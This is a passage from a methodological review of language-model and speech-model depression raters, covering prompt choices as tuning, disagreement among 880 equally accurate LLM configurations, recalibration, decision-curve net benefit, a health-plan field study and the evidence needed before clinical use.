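Researchers who use a language model to rate depression must choose the model, word the request, and decide how the model should answer and how to turn its answers into a score. If they try several options on the test interviews and report the best, they are tuning on the test data. Even if they choose without looking at any results, another team could reasonably choose differently, and its equally accurate rater might give the same patient a different score. Relying on one rater's score for a patient therefore assumes that another equally accurate rater would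 give a similar score.

### Choosing a prompt is tuning

The answer format alone can change a model's error several-fold. In the MADRS tests by Kebe and colleagues, QwQ 32B, an open model that writes out its reasoning before answering, had an MAE of 21.09 points when it gave a single total and 4.03 when software added up its symptom ratings. Unusable answers may account for some of the gap, because the researchers counted each one as the largest possible error. More detailed instructions also helped one version of Qwen 3 Next, which had an average error of 0.88 points per symptom with definitions and worked examples in the prompt and 1.15 with neither.

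The same change to a prompt can help one model and harm another. When Vail and colleagues added detailed scoring conventions, the MAE on the Hamilton scale fell from 3.2 to 2.7 points for GPT OSS but rose from 3.3 to 3.8 for Gemini Pro. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge 100 psychiatric symptoms in each of three simulated interviews. Adding definitions of the symptoms raised GPT-5.1's accuracy from 70 to 72% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 67 to 62%. Developers therefore have to find a good prompt for each model by trial and error, then do the final test on interviews they didn't use to choose it.

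Lenz and colleagues used the same three interviews to choose among ten models and to compare the chosen model with 108 clinicians. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro tied for the highest accuracy, and the researchers chose GPT-5.1 because it did slightly better in two of the three interviews. It scored 72%, against the clinicians' average of 68%. Choosing the best of ten models this way probably inflated the lead.

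Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Distress Rating in Korean Psycho-Oncology Interviews*, were more careful. They compared two scoring guides and two ways of supplying the transcript in a pilot, then kept the prompt the same for all three models. They call the prompt "zero-shot" because it contains no worked examples, but choosing it in a pilot is still tuning, which would bias the results if the pilot included any of the test interviews. *Dep-LLM* (2026) describes its method as training-free, but it suggests that users take a small held-out validation set and adjust the threshold for calling someone depressed, which is the usual way to tune a trained model.

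### 880 raters, the same interviews

Lin measured how much these choices matter by building every combination of the options below and applying each one to the 189 DAIC-WOZ interviews.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Language model | 11 open models with 1.2 to 21 billion parameters |
| Text supplied | Participant's words only, or the whole conversation |
| Instruction | Complete the questionnaire; rate as a psychiatrist; count only symptoms the participant reports; answer as the participant would; use every cue |
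| Answer format | Digits for each symptom; letters A to D; the same letters in reverse order; or one overall total |
| Reading the answer | Most likely answer, or probability-weighted average |

Combining the options gives 11 × 2 × 5 × 4 × 2 = 880 raters. A rater flagged a participant if its PHQ-8 estimate was 10 or more. Lin registered the hypotheses and fixed the analysis code before comparing any rating with the participants' own scores. Lin later ran the same code on the 86 interviews that E-DAIC adds.

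The 880 raters had a median AUC of 0.75, and 540 of them reached 0.70. Two raters drawn at random from those 540 disagreed on 40% of participants on average, in both the original and the added interviews, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. Half of the 880 raters flagged one participant whose PHQ-8 score was only 5, and no participant got the same decision from every rater.

On average, raters with an AUC of at least 0.70 flagged people with few or no symptoms 35% of the time. If a share π of raters flags someone, two randomly chosen raters disagree about that person with a probability of about 2π(1 − π). If π were 0.35 for such a person with few or no symptoms, they would disagree 46% of the time, so disagreement is not confined to borderline cases.

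*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) calls this predictive multiplicity, and argues that relying on a single model exposes some patients to arbitrary predictions. Predictive multiplicity also affects ordinary medical models. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) trained 59,400 models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, varying the method, the measurements and the hospital. The models' average AUC was above 0.9, but for a typical patient 12% of them recommended a different decision from the majority. Two models drawn at random would therefore disagree about at most 21% of patients. Training on 10,000 patients instead of 400 reduced the share that differed from the majority only from 12% to 11%.

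The size of the problem depends on which models count as alternatives. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) found that many similarly accurate models can exist with little conflict if their predictions overlap. In Lin's data, disagreement fell to 31% among 44 raters that used conventional instructions, digits and summed symptoms. It was 12% among the 75 raters whose AUC, sensitivity and specificity were all at least 0.70, but a clinic can identify those 75 only if it already has patients' questionnaire scores.

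### Why AUC misses a shifted threshold

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose rater A gives three people scores of 6, 8 and 12, and rater B gives them 11, 13 and 17. The two raters have the same AUC, but with a cut-off of 10, A flags one person and B flags all three.

Lin compared each model's median-AUC configuration and used two of them to illustrate the problem. The table shows how those two classified 100 people, 30 of whom screen positive on the questionnaire.

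| | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| People flagged | 24 | 80 |
| Positive screens found | 16 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| False alarms | 8 | 51 |
| Correct decisions | 78 | 48 |

This pair had the largest gap in share flagged of any with nearly equal AUCs. It is also weak evidence about the two models in general, because the median Qwen2.5 7B configuration, ranked by share flagged, would flag 67 people, not 24. But large gaps were common. Among raters with an AUC of at least 0.70, pairs whose AUCs were within 0.02 of each other typically differed by 28 percentage points in the share of people they flagged.

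Most of this variation came from how far a rater's scores were too high or too low on average. Near the middle of the range, each extra point of over-rating flagged about 13 more people per 100. Small choices could move the scores that far:

- Telling the model to count only symptoms the participant reported lowered the median share flagged by 27 percentage points.
- Reversing the letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", typically moved the share by 21 points and in one case by 85.
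- Running the same Qwen model in compressed form with different software typically changed 21% of decisions.

Larger models ranked people more accurately but were no better calibrated. The largest, gpt-oss 20B, had a median AUC of 0.81, but its typical configuration identified only 31% of positive screens.

### How much of a score comes from the rater

Generalizability theory, which psychologists developed to study the reliability of measurements, separates differences between people from differences due to the way researchers measured them. With several language models scoring the same people, each score is

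score = overall mean + person effect + model effect + person-by-model effect

The person effect is how far a person's average score across all models lies from the overall mean. The model effect is how far a model's average score across all people lies from that mean. The person-by-model effect is any difference from the mean that these two effects don't explain, such as when one model rates a quiet person unusually high.

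Lin added instructions, answer formats and the choice of text to this equation and applied it to the 330 raters that summed probability-weighted symptom scores.

| Source of differences in scores | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Language model | 30.0% |
| Model and answer format in combination | 15.8% |
| Stable differences between participants | 10.5% |
| Participant and model in combination | 8.1% |
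| Instruction | 7.7% |
| Answer format | 5.9% |
| Everything else | 22.0% |

The choice of model explained almost three times as much of the variance as stable differences between participants. In the added interviews, model choice explained 26.2% and participant differences 13.0%.

The theory also predicts how much averaging several raters would help. Dependability is the share of variance in the averaged score that comes from the person:

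dependability = V(person) ÷ [V(person) + V(model)/n + V(person-by-model)/n]

where V is a variance and n is the number of models averaged. The three variances were 2.44, 6.94 and 1.87, so if only the model varied, dependability would be 0.22 for one model and 0.75 for the average of 11. With every other choice included, it was 0.11 for a single rater and 0.55 for the average of all 330. For ranking people, the model effect drops out because it moves everyone equally, and the figure for one model rises from 0.22 to 0.57.

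These shares depend on which models the study used as raters. Several of the models were small, and those with a median AUC near 0.6 could barely distinguish depressed participants from the others, which reduces the participants' share. The ratio of model to participant variance was 2.8 with all models included and ranged from 1.9 to 6.3 when each developer's models were left out in turn, so the model variance was always larger.

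### Recalibrating with 40 local patients

If one rater flags 24 people in 100 and another flags 80, they must disagree about at least 56. Such differences in the number of people flagged accounted for 38 of the 40 percentage points of disagreement among raters with an AUC of at least 0.70. This suggests that giving each rater its own cut-off would be a simple fix.

Lin tested this by drawing 40 participants at random to stand in for a clinic's own patients who had completed the PHQ-8. Lin kept only the raters with an AUC of at least 0.70 among those 40. One method set each rater's cut-off so that it flagged about the same share of the 40 as had screened positive. The table shows results for the remaining participants, averaged over 200 draws.

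| Cut-off | Raters disagree about | Correct decisions | Positive screens found (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for every rater | 40% | 61% | 83% |
| Matched to the share who screened positive | 20% | 75% | 56% |
| Set by linear regression | 16% | 75% | 42% |
| Highest that finds 80% of the 40 patients' positive screens | 27% | 68% | 78% |

In the added interviews, matching the share raised accuracy from 59% to 75% and cut disagreement from 40% to 21%. Flagging nobody would be right for about 70% of the DAIC-WOZ participants, so the gain in accuracy is less impressive than it looks. Most of the raters had been flagging too many people, so the recalibrated raters missed more of those who screened positive.

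The repair is an exploratory result because Lin added this analysis after seeing both sets of interviews. One registered prediction was that calibrating with 40 patients would at least halve the range in the share flagged. With a different calibration method, that range shrank only from 100 to 58 percentage points.

Moving a cut-off does not change the order in which a rater ranks people, so raters still made opposite decisions about one person in five. When each rater with an AUC of at least 0.70 selected the same number of people, two raters disagreed about 18% of participants, and about 30% of the people one rater selected were not selected by the other. Labelling 80 patients instead of 40 left disagreement at 20%.

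Recalibration may also fail when the setting changes. Subtracting each rater's average error in the DAIC-WOZ interviews over-corrected its scores in the added interviews, where raters flagged a median of 23% of participants although 34% screened positive. Cut-offs chosen to match the share of positive screens in DAIC-WOZ did better, flagging a median of 37%. Carefully selecting a model configuration on more data also worked fairly well. The Qwen2.5 14B configuration that was most accurate on the 189 DAIC-WOZ interviews, with its cut-off set on those interviews, classified 79% of the new participants correctly and flagged 83% of those who screened positive.

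### Agreement between models can be misleading

Averaging or voting also reduces the dependence on one rater. The majority vote of the recalibrated raters was right for 78% of participants, compared with 75% for a single rater. The gain was small because the raters often made the same mistakes. If two raters are each right for 75 people in 100 and disagree on 20, they must both be right for 65 people and both wrong for 15.

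Other studies suggest that models share errors on particular symptoms. *A Cautious Integration With AI in the Clinic* found that ChatGPT repeatedly over-rated insomnia and physical symptoms on the Hamilton scale, and Vail and colleagues found that all five of their models over-rated insomnia. In *EviDial* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), five automated judges agreed on 87% of their decisions about the evidence in depression interviews, but together they provided only about as much information as 1.4 independent judges.

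A clinic could decline to score people when the raters disagree about them. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* reports that combining models and abstaining in this way reduces conflicting predictions and improves accuracy. When Lin required at least 80% of raters to agree, accuracy rose to 86% for the 71% of participants who still got a decision. But 21 of the 45 people who had screened positive got no decision, compared with 22 of the 104 who had screened negative. The people most in need of assessment were the most likely to go unscored, so the method depends on someone else assessing them.

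### When the transcript does not contain the answer

Raters may disagree partly because the interview doesn't cover every symptom they must rate. Xu and colleagues used language models to check whether each transcript contained enough evidence to judge each symptom. The models found enough for 1.9% of participant-symptom pairs in E-DAIC, compared with 74.1% in a set of Chinese psychiatric interviews. If a participant never mentions appetite, one rater may assume it is normal and another may infer a problem from the person's low mood. This would explain why telling models to treat unmentioned symptoms as absent had such a large effect.

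The 1.9% may be too low. The researchers first had a language model reformat the E-DAIC transcripts, which could have removed some evidence, and they set a strict standard for showing that a symptom was absent. Two human annotators, with a third resolving disagreements, checked 120 of the judgements and agreed with the automated verdict on 76.5% of them.

Xu and colleagues also show that equally accurate models can make different mistakes. GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen-plus each judged 52 of 87 symptoms correctly. All three were right about 42, and at least one was right about 64, so for 22 symptoms, whether the judgment was correct depended on the model.

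### Would stronger models agree?

Lin's raters were open models with at most 21 billion parameters, because the licence did not allow sending the interviews to outside companies. The models also had to answer without first writing out their reasoning, which may have made their ratings more sensitive to the prompt. When Kebe and colleagues varied the definitions and examples in the prompt, the average error per symptom ranged from 0.88 to 1.15 for the standard version of Qwen 3 Next, but only from 0.89 to 0.98 for the version that reasons first.

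Stronger models have agreed much more closely with clinicians in interviews that ask about the symptoms. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash rate 39 items in interviews with 101 Korean cancer patients. The intraclass correlations with the psychiatrists' ratings were 0.87, 0.84 and 0.82, compared with about 0.90 between psychiatrists. The psychiatrists rated 19% of the items as clinically significant, and the models 20 to 22%. Each model differed from the psychiatrists on 6 to 9% of these decisions, so any two models disagreed with each other on at most 17%.

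These results are compatible with the 40%, because all three models used the same prompt and the interviews covered the items they had to rate. Claude and Gemini also found significantly more symptoms than the psychiatrists. The most common clear mistake was misjudging how severe a symptom had to be to count, again a shifted threshold.

An updated version of *Explaining GPTs' Schema of Depression* (2024) reports that GPT-5 agreed slightly less with self-reported depression than an earlier GPT model did. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 as automated graders on five clinical tasks outside depression. Each model agreed well with physicians on only some tasks, and those tasks differed between models. Nobody appears to have repeated the 880-rater experiment with models this strong or published a reply to it.

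All the interviews in that experiment were in English and came from one laboratory, so its figures may not apply to therapy sessions or other languages. Accuracy was also judged against a self-report questionnaire, which affects which raters counted as accurate but not the 44% disagreement among all 880 raters, since measuring disagreement requires no true score. The ratings followed the severity of post-traumatic stress about as closely as that of depression. Scores on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.84 among these participants, too strongly to show which condition the ratings reflected.

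No clinicians rated the same transcripts, so it is unclear whether people would have agreed more than the language models did. In the study by Lenz and colleagues, pairs of clinicians who had watched the same video gave the same rating to 65.4% of symptoms. This is not directly comparable with the 60% agreement between language-model raters, because the clinicians had three answer options and were mostly early in their careers.

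Barreñada and colleagues argue that conflicting predictions do not rule out using a model, because decisions based on it can still benefit patients on average. That argument applies only to the model researchers tested. Lin therefore recommends keeping the language model, its compression, the software, the transcription method and the wording the same, and testing the system again as a new instrument if any of them changes. Otherwise, a software update between two appointments could look like a change in the patient's depression.

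## What a predicted score is worth in a clinic

Even an accurate score has clinical value only if someone acts on it and the patient does better as a result. Which errors matter most depends on how the clinic uses the score.

| Use | Decision | Costliest error | Figure to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening people who have not sought help | Whom to assess for depression | False alarms, which use up assessment time | Share of flagged people who are depressed |
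| Triage of people already referred | Whom to see first | Too low a score for a severely ill person, who then waits longer | Share of severe cases near the front of the queue |
| Monitoring between visits | Whom to call early | A missed relapse, or so many false alerts that staff ignore them | Accuracy of change scores within one patient |
| Support for a clinician's rating | Whether to look again | Agreement with a wrong rating | Share of wrong ratings the software catches |

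A model that scores everyone five points too high would flag far too many people in screening. The same fault would not matter in triage, which uses only the order of the scores, or in monitoring, where a constant error cancels out.

### How prevalence changes what a flag means

Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 patients with a model that detects major depression with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. The results depend heavily on prevalence, the share of those patients who are depressed.

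| | General practice, 10% depressed | Specialist clinic, 50% depressed |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed, flagged | 80 | 400 |
| Depressed, missed | 20 | 100 |
| Not depressed, flagged | 180 | 100 |
| Not depressed, not flagged | 720 | 400 |
| Share of flagged people who are depressed | 31% | 80% |
| Share of unflagged people who are depressed | 3% | 20% |

The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition. In general practice, more than two in three flagged patients are not depressed, because patients without depression outnumber those with it nine to one. In the specialist clinic, most flagged patients are depressed, but one in five unflagged patients is too, so staff could not safely send the unflagged patients home.

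The figures in the specialist column may be too favorable. Patients there who do not have depression often have another mental illness, and a model trained to separate depressed people from healthy ones may wrongly flag more than 20% of them.

### Scores close to the cut-off

An average error of 4 to 5 points is large compared with the distance between most people's scores and the cut-off. If the errors are roughly normal and the model is well calibrated, actual scores vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of about 5.0 points for an MAE of 4 and about 6.3 for an MAE of 5. The table shows the chance that a person's actual PHQ-8 score is 10 or more.

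| Predicted PHQ-8 | MAE of 4 | MAE of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14% | 19% |
| 7 | 31% | 34% |
| 10 | 54% | 53% |
| 13 | 76% | 71% |
| 16 | 90% | 85% |

For someone with a predicted score of 10, the model is little better than a coin toss at telling whether the actual score is above or below 10. Many people fall in this uncertain range because calibrated predictions cluster around the average. If actual scores have a standard deviation of 6 points, predictions with an MAE of 4 have a standard deviation of only about 3.3. In a group whose average score is near 10, most people get a prediction between 7 and 13.

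A clinic could report a probability instead of a yes or no. "About a 30% chance of screening positive" describes a predicted score of 7 more accurately than "negative", and it lets the clinician weigh the downsides of acting.

### Net benefit

Sensitivity and specificity do not show whether 180 false alarms are a fair price for finding 80 depressed people. Decision curve analysis, a method introduced in 2006, answers this by asking how likely depression must be before assessment is worthwhile. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives this threshold probability from two quantities: the gain G from assessing someone who is depressed and the loss L from assessing someone who is not. Assessing a person whose chance of depression is p pays off on average if p × G is greater than (1 − p) × L, so the threshold is

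pₜ = L / (L + G)

A clinician who would interview nine healthy people to find one depressed person has a threshold of 10%. The net benefit of a model among N patients is then

net benefit = (true positives / N) − (false positives / N) × pₜ / (1 − pₜ)

The second term converts false alarms into the same units as cases found. *Decision curve analysis* explains that researchers plot net benefit over a range of reasonable thresholds and compare it with intervening on everyone and intervening on no one, neither of which needs a model. The table does this for the 1,000 general-practice patients, with net benefit multiplied by 1,000.

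| Threshold | Use the model | Assess everyone | Assess no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 76 | 82 | 0 |
| 5% | 71 | 53 | 0 |
| 10% | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 35 | −125 | 0 |
| 40% | −40 | −500 | 0 |

At a threshold of 10%, using the model is worth as much as finding 60 depressed people with no false alarms. At this cut-off, using the model is the best of the three policies for thresholds between about 3% and 31%. In the specialist clinic, the range is 20% to 80%. A specialist who would assess anyone with a 10% chance of depression should therefore assess everyone, flagged or not.

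### A field study of health-plan calls

The largest test of such a model on routine conversations comes from the US insurer Highmark Health and Ellipsis Health, which makes the model. In *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System*, Karlin, Henry and colleagues (2025) used recorded telephone calls between the insurer's members and the case managers who help them coordinate their care. The case managers had asked the PHQ-9 questions during the calls. Annotators found those passages, and the team removed them from the transcripts and masked them with noise in the audio.

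The researchers started with 2,626 calls. The abstract reports 2,086 recordings with a questionnaire, and the methods section reports 2,083 with complete answers to the eight items needed. The researchers excluded 76 that involved minors, voicemail or more than two speakers, or where separating the speakers failed. They randomly divided the other 2,007 into 1,336 for development and 671 for a blind test. No member appeared in both sets, and Ellipsis received the scores for the blind set only after submitting its predictions.

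The model combines a network that analyses the sound with one that analyses the transcript, so its results do not measure how accurate predictions from the transcript alone would be. On the blind set, the mean absolute error was 4.06 points. Always predicting the average score would give an error of about 5, judging from the published spread of scores. The concordance correlation coefficient was 0.54. This measure falls below the ordinary correlation if predictions are too high, too low or too tightly bunched.

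If errors are roughly normal, an error of 4.06 points means that someone with a prediction in the middle of a severity band has only about a 38% chance of an actual score in that band. This is true even though, as Karlin and colleagues point out, the error is smaller than a band, which spans five scores.

| PHQ-8 cut-off | People at or above it | AUC | Sensitivity and specificity | Share of flagged people at or above it |
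|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 558 | 0.85 | 76% | 94% |
| 10 | 379 | 0.81 | 72% | 77% |
| 15 | 205 | 0.79 | 72% | 53% |
| 20 | 64 | 0.79 | 72% | 21% |

The last column follows from the others. Its values fall mainly because severe depression is rarer, not because the model is much worse at detecting it. For triage, the bottom row matters most. The model would put 216 people at the front of the queue, 46 of them with severe symptoms, and place another 18 people with severe symptoms behind them. Karlin and colleagues say the model gave severely depressed members scores that were too low, and attribute this to how few of them were in its training data. Regression towards the mean would produce the same error even if the training data included many severely depressed people.

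At the usual cut-off of 10, the 77% depends on the unusually high prevalence in the blind set, where 56% of people scored 10 or more. A third of the people the model did not flag did too, so a case manager willing to assess anyone with a 20% chance of scoring that high would do better assessing everyone than following the flags. A lower cut-off for flagging would narrow the gap.

### Were the results the same for every subgroup?

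The paper describes the model's performance as consistent across subgroups, citing an AUC that hardly changes. In the blind set, at the cut-off of 10, all 11 subgroups have an AUC of 0.81 and a sensitivity and specificity of 72%. Results for groups as small as 51 people should differ by chance even if the model works equally well for everyone. The tables probably repeat the overall result for each subgroup, so they are not evidence of consistency.

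The average error was 3.62 points for people aged 65 or over and 4.32 for those aged 40 to 64. Errors were also larger for members from more disadvantaged areas, as measured by a Social Vulnerability Index based on their postcodes.

| Social vulnerability | MAE, development set | MAE, blind set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 3.76 | 3.83 |
| 2 | 3.90 | 4.04 |
| 3 | 3.98 | 4.18 |
| 4 (highest) | 4.24 | 4.57 |

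The highest group had only 51 people in the blind set, so the gap there could be due to chance. But the error rises at every step in both sets, and if the groups were really alike, each set would have about a 1 in 24 chance of showing that order. The cause might be poorer transcription, different ways of talking about distress or a wider spread of scores. The insurer had no data on race or ethnicity, so the study could not check for differences between racial or ethnic groups.

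### Could the calls still reveal the score?

Removing the questionnaire did not remove everything the case manager learned from it, because the network that analyses transcripts received both sides of the conversation. A case manager who has just heard answers adding up to 20 may ask about safety or offer a referral, and those words would remain in the transcript. Karlin and colleagues do not report accuracy for the part of each call before the questionnaire, which would be a cleaner test. They also acknowledge that errors in separating the speakers affected the removal of the questions.

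Three of the seven authors are affiliated with Ellipsis. The company also processed the calls, employed the annotators and ran the analyses, although a separate team did the annotation. Withholding the blind scores limited the company's ability to tune the model to them, but it could still make favourable choices about what to analyse and how to describe it. An independent repeat would therefore be more convincing. The study was also retrospective, so nobody used the predictions to change a member's care.

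### What the score adds to asking

The strongest objection to these tools is that they usually predict a score that a clinic could get by giving the patient a questionnaire that takes a few minutes, such as the eight-question PHQ-8.

A predictor trained on questionnaire scores also inherits the questionnaire's mistakes and adds its own. In a review for the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening, O’Connor, Perdue and colleagues (2023), in *Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults*, give the PHQ-9 a sensitivity and specificity of 85% for major depression. The PHQ-2, which asks only its first two questions, has a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 67% at a cut-off of 2. Now take a speech model that predicts the PHQ-9 result with a sensitivity and specificity of 80%. Suppose that, among people with the same questionnaire result, its errors are unrelated to whether they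 are depressed. Among 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are depressed, the model flags

0.80 × 85 + 0.20 × 15 = 71 depressed people

where 85 is the number the questionnaire finds and 15 the number it misses. The table shows the alternatives, with net benefit per 1,000 patients at a threshold of 10%.

| Method | Depressed people found | False alarms | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 | 85 | 135 | 70 |
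| PHQ-2 | 91 | 297 | 58 |
| Speech model, 80% accurate against the PHQ-9 | 71 | 261 | 42 |
| Speech model, 72% accurate, as in the blind set | 65 | 311 | 31 |

Two spoken questions would be more useful than either speech model. The models also save less time than they seem to. If a PHQ-9 takes three minutes, giving it to 1,000 people takes 50 hours. The 80% model saves those 50 hours but flags 112 more people, and their diagnostic interviews take 56 hours at half an hour each.

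A clinic could instead give the PHQ-9 only to the people the model flags. It would need 332 questionnaires instead of 1,000, and only 108 healthy people would go on to an interview. But it would find 68 of the 100 depressed people instead of 85. That might be a reasonable tradeoff for an insurer that cannot question every caller. Case managers in the health-plan study spent nearly 20% of their call time on the PHQ-9, and Karlin and colleagues would rather they spent it on members' own concerns.

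### Three replies to the objection

**Passive monitoring.** Software could score conversations that happen anyway, so a clinic could follow patients every week without sending forms. But models have so far detected change within one person at little better than chance. If the errors in two predictions are unrelated and the MAE is 4, the predicted score would have to change by about 14 points before a clinician could be 95% confident that the change was real. Sikorski, Löwe and colleagues (2025) calculate a threshold of 4.4 points for the PHQ-9 itself in *Potential Harms of Feedback After Web-Based Depression Screening*.

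Monitoring with the real questionnaire has shown little benefit either. In *Depression follow-up monitoring with the PHQ-9*, Kendrick, Dowrick and colleagues randomised 189 general practices in England and Wales. Of these, 48 withdrew, and the rest recruited 529 patients with new episodes of depression. In the intervention practices, patients filled in a PHQ-9 soon after diagnosis, and their doctors were supposed to repeat it 10 to 35 days later. After 12 weeks, BDI-II scores were only 0.46 points lower in the intervention practices than in the others (95% interval from 2.16 lower to 1.26 higher). Quality of life was slightly better at 26 weeks, a secondary result that the researchers want others to replicate.

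Only 40.9% of the patients in Kendrick and colleagues' intervention group had a follow-up PHQ-9 on record, so the trial may have underestimated what regular monitoring could do. Since 84% of the same group completed the researchers' own assessment at 12 weeks, many of the missing forms probably reflect what the practices did rather than patients' refusal. Speech analysis needs no form, but automatic reminders might fix the problem more cheaply.

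Tieleman and colleagues note that patients who stop answering tend to be more depressed, but researchers can test a model only on people whose scores they have. The health-plan study left out 543 calls without complete answers. If some of those members declined the questions, the study excluded the people for whom a prediction would be most useful. Researchers could test the model better by persuading a sample of habitual non-responders to have one diagnostic interview and comparing the results with their predicted scores.

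People may play down their symptoms on a form and reveal them in conversation, so some of a model's apparent errors may be the questionnaire's errors. Karlin and colleagues looked for this in 42 calls where the model and the questionnaire differed by at least two severity categories. Five therapists who knew neither score listened to the calls with the questionnaire passages removed. Their ratings matched the model's category twice as often as the questionnaire's.

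This is weak support, because a rating counted as a match if it was within one category, and predictions cluster in the middle of the scale, within one category of almost any rating. The therapists also heard the conversation the model's prediction was based on, not the patient's answers. With an average error of about 4 points, at least one call in ten should have a gap of two categories, so there may be more such calls than the 42.

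A stronger test would measure whether adding the speech score to the questionnaire score improves the prediction of a diagnosis, a relapse or a hospital admission. A model that reproduced the questionnaire score perfectly would fail this test because it would add no information. A model trained on clinicians' diagnoses or later outcomes would have a better chance of passing.

### Do patients benefit when someone acts on a score?

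The PHQ-9 gives an idea of what a predicted score could achieve in screening, but expert bodies disagree about whether even the questionnaire helps. The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care (2025), in *Depression in Adults (Update)*, recommends against using questionnaires to screen all adults. It estimates that screening 100 people with the PHQ-9 finds 9 with depression, misses 2 and produces 13 false alarms. However, O'Connor and colleagues found that, across eight trials with 10,244 people, screening programmes lowered the odds of depression or significant symptoms by 40% after about six months.

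Stevermer and Cronk (2026), in *Is Questionnaire-Based Screening for Depression Worthwhile in Primary Care?*, trace the disagreement to which trials each side counted. The Canadian body used three trials in which the comparison group was not screened. The US body counted 17, but in 13 of them everyone filled in the questionnaire, and only the intervention group's clinicians saw the results. Stevermer, a member of the US task force at the time of writing, considers it reasonable to include these trials. However, most of the US programmes also added support that a speech model does not provide, such as help with referrals, and the benefit may come from that support.

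Trials that gave people little more than their score have had discouraging results. *The efficacy of automated feedback after internet-based depression screening* describes DISCOVER, a German trial of 1,178 people who screened positive online and had no diagnosis. Six months later, PHQ-9 scores had fallen by 3.4 points in people who received no feedback, 3.5 in those who received a standard message and 3.7 in those who received a personalised one. The groups were equally likely to have sought help. Because scores fell even without feedback, a speech tool piloted without a control group would look successful even if it had no effect.

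The messages may even have done some harm. Sikorski and colleagues reanalysed DISCOVER and found that suicidal thoughts had worsened after one month in 12.3% of people who received the standard message, against 6.4% of those who received none. The difference had disappeared by six months, and the personalised message showed no clear effect. The researchers tested many outcomes, so the difference at one month may be due to chance. Still, developers of an app that sends people automatic depression scores should check whether the scores worsen suicidal thoughts.

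In another German trial, in 64 general practices, neither sending the screening result to the doctor nor sending it to both doctor and patient reduced depression severity. Kreis, König and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-effectiveness of targeted feedback interventions after depression screening in primary care*, found less than a 50% probability that either kind of feedback was cost-effective. The cost-effectiveness figures were better for patients whose depression was confirmed by an interview a month later. That comparison was exploratory, but if it is right, false alarms reduce the benefit of feedback, and a speech model that produces more of them than the questionnaire would reduce it further.

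Providing treatment along with the score does not guarantee a benefit. The UK National Screening Committee's *Screening for depression in adults* (2026) includes a US trial of 1,500 people with recent heart disease. One group had PHQ-8 screening followed by organised treatment for those who screened positive, another had screening with a note to the clinician, and the third had neither. After 18 months, each group had lost an average of 0.06 quality-adjusted life years, and the groups had similar numbers of depression-free days (343, 351 and 339).

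The committee also describes a Taiwanese study that compared nearly five million adults who answered two screening questions at a health check with an equal number who did not. The screened group had a 63% higher rate of newly treated depression and a 7% lower rate of psychiatric hospital admission, with no overall difference in suicide. People chose whether to attend, so the lower admission rate may partly reflect differences between those who attended and those who did not, even after statistical adjustment.

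## Evidence and regulation before clinical use

Most studies so far have tested a model on people from the project that built it. Before a clinic relies on a depression score, researchers also need to test the finished model on patients from elsewhere, run it in the clinic without letting its scores affect care, and run a trial of its effect on patients. The clinic then has to keep checking it. Each test rules out a different reason for distrusting the score, and the cheapest come first so that a poor model fails before anyone pays for a trial.

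| Stage | Design | Sample size | Result that should stop the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal validation | Nested cross-validation by person, or a locked test set | About 300 people | No clear gain over the mean-prediction baseline, or over what the clinic already knows, such as the diagnosis |
| External validation | Frozen model, patients from other clinics | About 700, including 60 with severe depression | Even after local recalibration, the model is no more useful than two spoken questions |
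| Silent trial | The software scores live conversations, but clinicians never see the scores | About 400 consecutive patients | It finds almost no severe cases that clinicians had missed, or often fails to produce a score |
| Trial of effects on care | Some clinics receive the scores and others do not | About 3,900 patients in 200 clinics | The results rule out a worthwhile benefit, or suicidal thoughts worsen |
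| Monitoring | A random sample of patients also fills in the questionnaire | About 100 per site each quarter | The average error moves by 2 points or more |

### Where the sample sizes come from

**Internal validation** rules out the possibility that the model only learned quirks of its training sample. Suppose its true R² is 0.10. Its squared errors are then lower than the baseline's by an average of 10% of the variance in scores, but the gain varies between people with a standard deviation of about 62%, if scores and errors are roughly normal. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gain, a study needs

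(2.8 × 0.62 / 0.10)² ≈ 300 people

where 2.8 is the usual multiplier for 80% power at the 5% significance level. A model with a gain too small for 300 people to reveal is unlikely to help with individual patients.

**External validation** rules out dependence on one project's interviewer, microphones or recruits. The researchers must freeze everything that affects the score, including the prompt, the transcription software and the cut-off. They then need a precise calibration slope, which is 1 if the predictions are spread out by the right amount. For a well-calibrated model, the 95% margin on the slope is about

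1.96 × √((1 − R²) / (R² × n))

If a model's R² is 0.35, estimating it to within ±0.1 takes about 710 people. A validation study also needs enough severely depressed people. If the model detects 80% of severe cases, estimating that figure to within 10 percentage points takes about 62 of them. In the health-plan study's blind set, about one person in ten scored 20 or more, so finding 62 would take about 650 patients. In a general practice where one patient in fifty is that ill, it would take 3,100. With 671 people, the blind set was large enough for this estimate, but it was a random share of one insurer's calls and therefore not an external test. Each language also needs its own validation.

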